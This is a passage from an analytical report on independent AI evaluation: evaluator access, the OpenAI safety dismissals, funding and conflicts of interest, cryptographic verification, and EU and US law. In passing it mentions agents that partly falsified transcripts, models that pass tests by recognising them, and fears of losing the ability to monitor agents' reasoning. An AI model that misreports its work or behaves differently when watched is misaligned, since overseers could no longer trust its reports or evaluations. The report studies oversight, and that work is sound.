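If 20 people know something and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator has an 88% chance of finding out. If the company approves only three of the 20 for interviews, the chance falls to 27%. If the evaluator can interview all 20 but fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance is 33%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which overstates the evaluator's chances, because something that frightens one employee usually frightens the others.

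Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee with a complaint about management would therefore have to let management know about it first. Von Arx also pointed out that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages, where they might see what employees tell one another.

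Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken, a casual remark isn't good evidence, and a company has more to lose if a formal statement is wrong. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, and readers can draw their own inferences. But by asking for the attestation, Apollo reveals to OpenAI what it has heard, and sometimes who must have said it.

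### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had done it, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation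 of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also mentioned a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information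 with an outside AI safety organisation.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three have an obvious interest in denying misconduct, as does OpenAI in denying retaliation. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it usually keeps employment matters private. Both sides seem to agree that information shared outside the company was part of the dispute.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, the dismissals could make its remaining staff less willing to talk. An employee asked a question by METR doesn't know exactly what the three did, so can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, but such fear is what one would expect after an unexplained dismissal.

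OpenAI could reduce the fear without reopening the cases by publishing a short list of what staff may never tell an approved evaluator and promising in writing not to punish anyone for sharing anything else. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR staff like colleagues also encourages openness, but a written promise is more useful because an employee could later rely on it against a manager who thought the conversation had gone too far.

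### Standards and safe harbours

A small evaluator could avoid bargaining over every clause if developers accepted a common minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. If an evaluation meets the standard, readers learn something about how much freedom the evaluator had, but nothing about the model. The standard can't force a developer to open its records, though it could affect negotiations if enough evaluators refused to work on weaker terms. A minimum that every developer can accept will probably be well below employee-level access, so there is some risk that developers will treat it as all they need to offer.

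Legal safe harbours help researchers who have no contract with the developer. The developer promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow stated rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. A promise not to suspend their accounts is just as important, because researchers can't test the systems without an account.

In the condition for investigating, a safe harbour raises $r$, since the developer has no right to edit the results, and lowers the expected penalty for testing. It could also bring in far more people than a company would invite into its offices. These testers can study only the behaviour of systems the public can use, not training records or models the company uses only internally, and the safe harbour doesn't protect an employee who passes them documents. Developers also have to distinguish researchers from people who want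 instructions for an attack and call it research, which is difficult when both send the same prompts.

### Secure computing and cryptographic proofs

Some of the conflict over secrets would disappear if an evaluator could test a model without either side seeing the other's private material. In a secure computing environment, the developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the results they agreed to release come out. Special hardware can produce a signed statement of which software ran, so neither side has to rely entirely on the other's word.

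Evaluators need this protection too. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the people behind ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on their "semi-private" questions and held back their most secret set, because a model running on OpenAI's servers could have exposed the questions to the company. Evaluators whose tests contain sensitive information about cyberattacks have an even stronger reason for caution. A secure environment could let both use their best tests.

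Restricting the output makes exploration difficult, however. An evaluator might be allowed to ask whether a particular text is in the training data and get only a yes or no. Bucknall and colleagues think such answers could identify a copyright violation, but would probably not be enough for a thorough search for harmful content. An evaluator that can't browse the data can ask only about texts it has thought of, so it might miss a kind of harmful material that nobody had considered. Secure hardware can also have flaws, and evaluators can't use it to confirm that the developer loaded the model it really uses.

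Cryptography can help with that last problem. A developer can publish a short fingerprint of a file without revealing the file. It calculates

$$h = H(m, s),$$

where $m$ is the file, $s$ a secret random number and $H$ a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. If the developer later shows $m$ and $s$ to an inspector, the inspector can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file hasn't changed. A developer that publishes the fingerprint of a model's weights before an evaluation can't then substitute another model without an inspector being able to detect it.

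Evaluators could use the same method. METR could have published the fingerprint of its own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration before reading the company's estimate, and revealed its own afterwards. An evaluator could also publish the fingerprint of its full report next to the redacted version. A court or government that later obtained the full report could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it since.

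A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about a secret file is true without revealing the file. A developer could prove that the model with a given fingerprint scored at least 90% on a fixed set of tests, while keeping the weights secret. Such proofs take far more computation than running the model, so they are hard to use on the largest systems. They also prove only the exact statement. The model could still be dangerous despite a valid proof if the tests were poor, or if it behaved well because it recognised them.

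If a developer published a daily fingerprint of its incident log, an evaluator could later confirm that nobody had altered the log after that day. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the log was accurate or complete when the developer sealed it. For example, sealing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents had partly falsified would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

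## Who chooses and pays evaluators, and what laws require

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that experts worry about the independence of evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI get to choose. The worry applies even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator, because it can pick one whose methods or opinions suit it. If the developer does pay, the evaluator has another reason to please it.

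### Evaluators that take no money from developers

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from people who work at the leading ones.

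METR isn't short of money. A post in its *Updates* from August 2026 announced commitments of about \$71 million over six months. Its job advertisements have offered salaries of up to \$503,000, according to Business Standard. Paying that much to 50 people, more than it employs, would cost about \$25 million a year, so the commitments would cover nearly three years of salaries.

Donations free METR from having to please a paying client, but they don't directly reward it for investigating more thoroughly. Donors see the published report but rarely learn what the evaluator failed to check, especially if the developer has redacted much of the evidence, so they are likely to reward findings that attract attention. METR's staff may investigate thoroughly anyway because they care about the outcome, and donations let them do so. Donations would do less for an evaluator whose staff didn't already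 care.

In a statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. It also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

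Developers can also influence the text of unpaid evaluations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. When someone asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, Brundage replied that AVERI took no compensation for the work (quoted in MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

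### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make the models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's minimum would average \$200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors committed in six months.

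Anthropic pays Accenture directly. AFP reports that the company said it does so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt the models that Faculty evaluates. It could lose some of these customers if a report found that Claude was dangerous, even if Anthropic fully accepted the report. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

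Hiring Accenture still has advantages. It can recruit on a scale that a non-profit with a few dozen staff can't, and by Linda DeAngelo's reasoning about financial auditors, a firm with many other clients has more to lose by covering up for one. But that argument is weaker when much of the auditor's other business depends on the success of the client being audited. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and Accenture's sales of Claude make that trust harder to earn.

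More than 100 AI researchers signed the evaluators' public letter on the day of the announcement, calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP quotes three minimum conditions from the letter: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to break the second condition.

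The condition on payment excludes more than a bonus for a favourable report. It should also exclude a flat fee if the developer renews the contract only after favourable reports, though an outsider would struggle to prove that renewal depended on them. Read literally, it even excludes a government bounty for a confirmed danger, one of the few payments that give an evaluator a financial reason to look hard. The bonus in the Gujarat trial would probably meet the condition, because it depended on whether an auditor's readings were accurate, not on whether they were high or low.

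### Government institutes and control of the equipment

Taxpayers fund AISI and similar government institutes, so their staff don't need a developer's fees or a donor's approval. Their reasons to investigate are official duty, professional reputation and the chance to influence policy. But a government may also want its AI industry to succeed, which could put its institute under the kind of pressure that seems to have made American state bank examiners lenient.

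A foreign government can restrict an institute's access to models. The Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, and lifted the block in the autumn of 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. More British funding for AISI would not have removed the block.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways a government can get new tests written: write them itself, work with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave the job to AI companies. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing, applied in two steps that identify who is capable of the job and who is suitable for it. An AI company might easily be the most capable candidate to write a test of its own model but also the least suitable.

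*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* divides control of an evaluation into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the work requires. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. In the African projects, evaluators who had design authority but not infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence.

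The joint exercises had a similar division of labour, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member of the network, progressed from annotating data to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. No published document shows it running a model, though this doesn't prove that it couldn't have.

The result for the African projects follows partly from the paper's definitions, which count an evaluator as independent only if it can repeat its tests and keep going over time. That is almost impossible without control of the equipment. The definitions are still useful for looking at richer evaluators. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treats free credits from an AI provider as only partly under its control. By this standard,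 METR has secure funding but not a secure supply of models, and no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model.

### Too few people

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because it lacked talent, not money. METR had about 35 employees at the time, according to Business Standard. The forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on how they trained a model and built its safeguards. METR therefore needs people who keep up with frontier research, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

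Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on independent verification, says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules therefore make the shortage of evaluators worse. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between industry and auditing would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also temporarily keep some of the best-informed candidates out of work.

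Expert evaluators are scarce, but they have little bargaining power because developers control something even scarcer, which is time with a model before its release. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days but got only four, so it reduced the scope of its work. SecureBio said in its disclosure that an evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks only a legal requirement would change the balance of power.

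Such a requirement would increase demand for evaluators immediately, but training them takes years. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A viable business model would help attract people, but what they do once hired depends on what they are paid for.

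### What each source of money rewards

| Who pays | Example | Reasons to look harder | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Repeat fees, if the developer wants criticism | Repeat fees, if it doesn't; other business that depends on the developer |
| Donors | METR | Reputation for important findings; the staff's own concern | Need for future access; donors can't see effort |
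| A government | AISI | Official duty; influence on policy | Pay that doesn't depend on depth; concern for domestic industry |
| A pooled fund | Proposed | Accuracy, if the fund re-checks the work | A flat fee, if nobody re-checks it |
| An insurer | Proposed | Claims that the insurer avoids paying | A limit on what the insurer would have to pay |

Reputation helps in every case, but an evaluator has to show the public that it reports bad news and show developers that it keeps secrets and makes few mistakes. A thorough and discreet evaluator can do both. One that finds something serious may have to choose between satisfying the public and satisfying the developer, which decides whether to give it access again.

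### Pooled fees and random assignment

In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose and pay the evaluators. Suppose each evaluation earns the evaluator a profit of 100, and a developer that hires its own evaluator rehires it nine times in ten after a mild report but only half the time after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the evaluator 40 in expected profit next year. If the fund assigns evaluators at random, a harsh report doesn't affect the evaluator's chance of being hired again, so it costs the evaluator nothing.

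If evaluators are assigned at random each year from a list of four, each has a 25% chance of returning to the same developer the next year. Developers would spend much of their time explaining their systems to newcomers, and evaluators would lose what they had learned. Three-year assignments would avoid most of this. The Gujarat trial supports combining random assignment with central payment and re-checks, but it doesn't show that random assignment works alone.

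If a pooled fund paid evaluators, their income would no longer depend on their findings, but their access still could. A developer that couldn't dismiss its assigned evaluator could still answer the evaluator's questions slowly or narrowly. Developers would also have to accept any evaluator on the list, which conflicts with their wish to stop people from working at two companies at once. If the developers appointed the fund's managers, the evaluators on the list might all become lenient, since no developer would gain from strict ones.

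Anthropic's support for pooled or government funding is encouraging but incomplete, because a company can give up control over payment and still choose its evaluators and decide what they can access. Brundage and colleagues also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. These assessments could make reputation a better incentive for thorough work, because customers and governments would hear about shallow work before it led to an accident.

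### Bounties and insurers

A bounty open to anyone who demonstrates a dangerous flaw could bring in people no developer chose, including researchers in countries with no large evaluation organisation. Most would have only the access customers have, so they would find flaws in public systems but miss problems in training records or internal models. Bounties also conflict with the open letter's rule on contingent rewards, unless that rule applies only to embedded evaluators.

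An insurer has a reason to look for danger because it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose that it can hire an evaluator before it agrees to cover a system, and that the developer must fix any danger found. Hiring the evaluator saves the insurer money if

$$q\,d\,\min(H,M) \ge c,$$

where $q$, $d$ and $c$ are again the probability of danger, the share of dangers the evaluator would catch and the cost of the work. $H$ is the harm the developer would be liable for and $M$ the most the insurer has to pay. With the worked example's 10% risk and cost of 40, $M$ must be at least 400, or 1,333 if poor access lets the evaluator catch only 30% of dangers.

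An insurer is well placed to motivate evaluators to assess the risk of moderate accidents accurately, since it loses money if the evaluator is careless and loses a customer if the evaluator exaggerates. It has too little incentive to look for catastrophic risks, because the policy limits what it pays. If a disaster would cause harm of a million but the policy pays at most 300, finding the danger saves the insurer only 30 on average, so it won't spend 40 to find it. A developer could also switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

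Insurers can avoid the problem altogether by excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions. They also want governments to buy from frontier AI companies only if those companies have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This requirement would create demand for insurance, and a large enough minimum payout would give insurers a reason to care about the quality of evaluations.

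### Using assurance levels as a reward

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which could give developers a reason to open their records. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. An auditor can't award AAL-2 based only on the company's statements. If government buyers required AAL-2 for health or defence systems, a developer that refused access would lose sales.

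A published level would also help readers interpret an evaluation that found nothing, by showing how much the auditor had taken on trust. Customers could ask why a developer had settled for AAL-1 when its competitors had reached AAL-2.

But a developer that needs the label may look for an auditor who awards it easily. Brundage and colleagues hope to prevent this with their standard terms, their "auditor of auditors", and a requirement that auditors disclose their financial relationships. They also suggest giving boards, and in some cases regulators, the full report when the public gets a redacted one. An auditor has more reason to be thorough if an expert regulator will read the work.

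Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and would gain from more demand for audits. A government would want to compare what the audits cost with what they find, though the authors' interest doesn't make the proposals wrong.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest right to evidence. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that affects the whole Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

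Since August 2026, the Commission can use Article 101 to fine a developer that refuses access or, intentionally or negligently, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. If the Commission discovered one false answer in ten, the expected fine would be at most €60 million, and the developer might still lose less by hiding a danger than by disclosing it and delaying a valuable product.

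Article 55 of the Act partly deals with deliberate ignorance by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to document attempts to make them misbehave. Its weakness is that somebody has to ask the right question, as METR did about training pressure at Anthropic. A possible fine would make a developer take such a question more seriously, but it wouldn't help an official think of it.

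The Act's fines apply to developers, not to the experts the Commission appoints. An expert who studied the evidence carelessly would risk their reputation and future appointments, which are roughly the incentives evaluators already have. The Act therefore solves much of the access problem but leaves it to the Commission's contracts to motivate careful work.

The EU's Code of Practice covers evaluators that developers hire. MINT cites the Code as already requiring its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. NPR describes European law as recommending outside evaluators but not requiring them. The two descriptions are consistent because companies choose whether to sign the Code. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

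Signatories still choose their own evaluators. The Code also lets them skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could apply quite often. A public fund that trained evaluators would make that exception harder to use.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. An evaluator given four days and a standard interface would therefore find it hard to show that the developer had broken its commitment. Carly Tryens, in an article on AVERI's site that MINT describes, argues that rules like these demand security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep access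 through secure technology.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged, among other things, to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

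The accord is voluntary and one page long. Reuters reports that it doesn't say how the reviews should work, and TVN24 reports that it has no means of enforcement. A company could honour it by hiring a friendly evaluator for a week. It may still have some effect, because a company that signed publicly and then hired nobody would have to explain why.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
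|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator | The European Commission | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The Commission, for the experts it appoints | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| What the developer must supply | Documents, information and technical access on request | "Appropriate" access, information and time | Nothing specific |
| Penalty for withholding | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None of its own, but the Act's fines can still apply | None |
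| Penalty for a careless evaluator | No fine | No fine | None |

About a month later, researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed another open letter, which called voluntary commitments insufficient. According to TVN24, they proposed a body to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thought the AI Act was already adequate for managing the risk from uncontrolled systems. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, refused to sign because he thought the recent incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, evaluators could use an incident register to learn which mistakes to look for.

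### American bills

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have outside experts evaluate whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill partly because it would create a market for such work, which the article predicts would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More paid work would help with the shortage of evaluators. But to judge whether a framework works in practice, evaluators also have to find out whether the developer's staff follow it. If a bill created clients for evaluators without giving them a right to records that show this, they would mostly be assessing the written frameworks.

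The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a legal defence if someone sued it over injuries or property damage that its model had caused. Developers would therefore have a reason to seek certification and to give the certifier whatever it asked for.

The same defence could weaken a developer's own reason to test. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test, staying ignorant cost it an average of 20, all in penalties. If those penalties came from lawsuits that certification always defeated, staying ignorant would cost nothing, and the developer would test only as much as its certifier required. Certifiers competing for the developer's business might be lenient, so the attorney general would have to identify lenient certifiers and revoke their approved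 status.

The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This addresses careless work more directly than the European rules do. But enrolment wouldn't entitle an auditor to see a developer's records. The developer's own staff would often be best placed to report a careless audit, and they may not want to complain about a lenient one.

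NPR reported just after the accord that no law required outside evaluation of AI models or said how extensive it should be. Illinois SB 315 appears to be an exception. A law that makes developers hire auditors raises the demand for audits, but it recreates the old system in Gujarat if developers also choose and pay the auditors. To avoid that, the law would have to give auditors a right of access to records and staff, and make someone else responsible for checking the audits.
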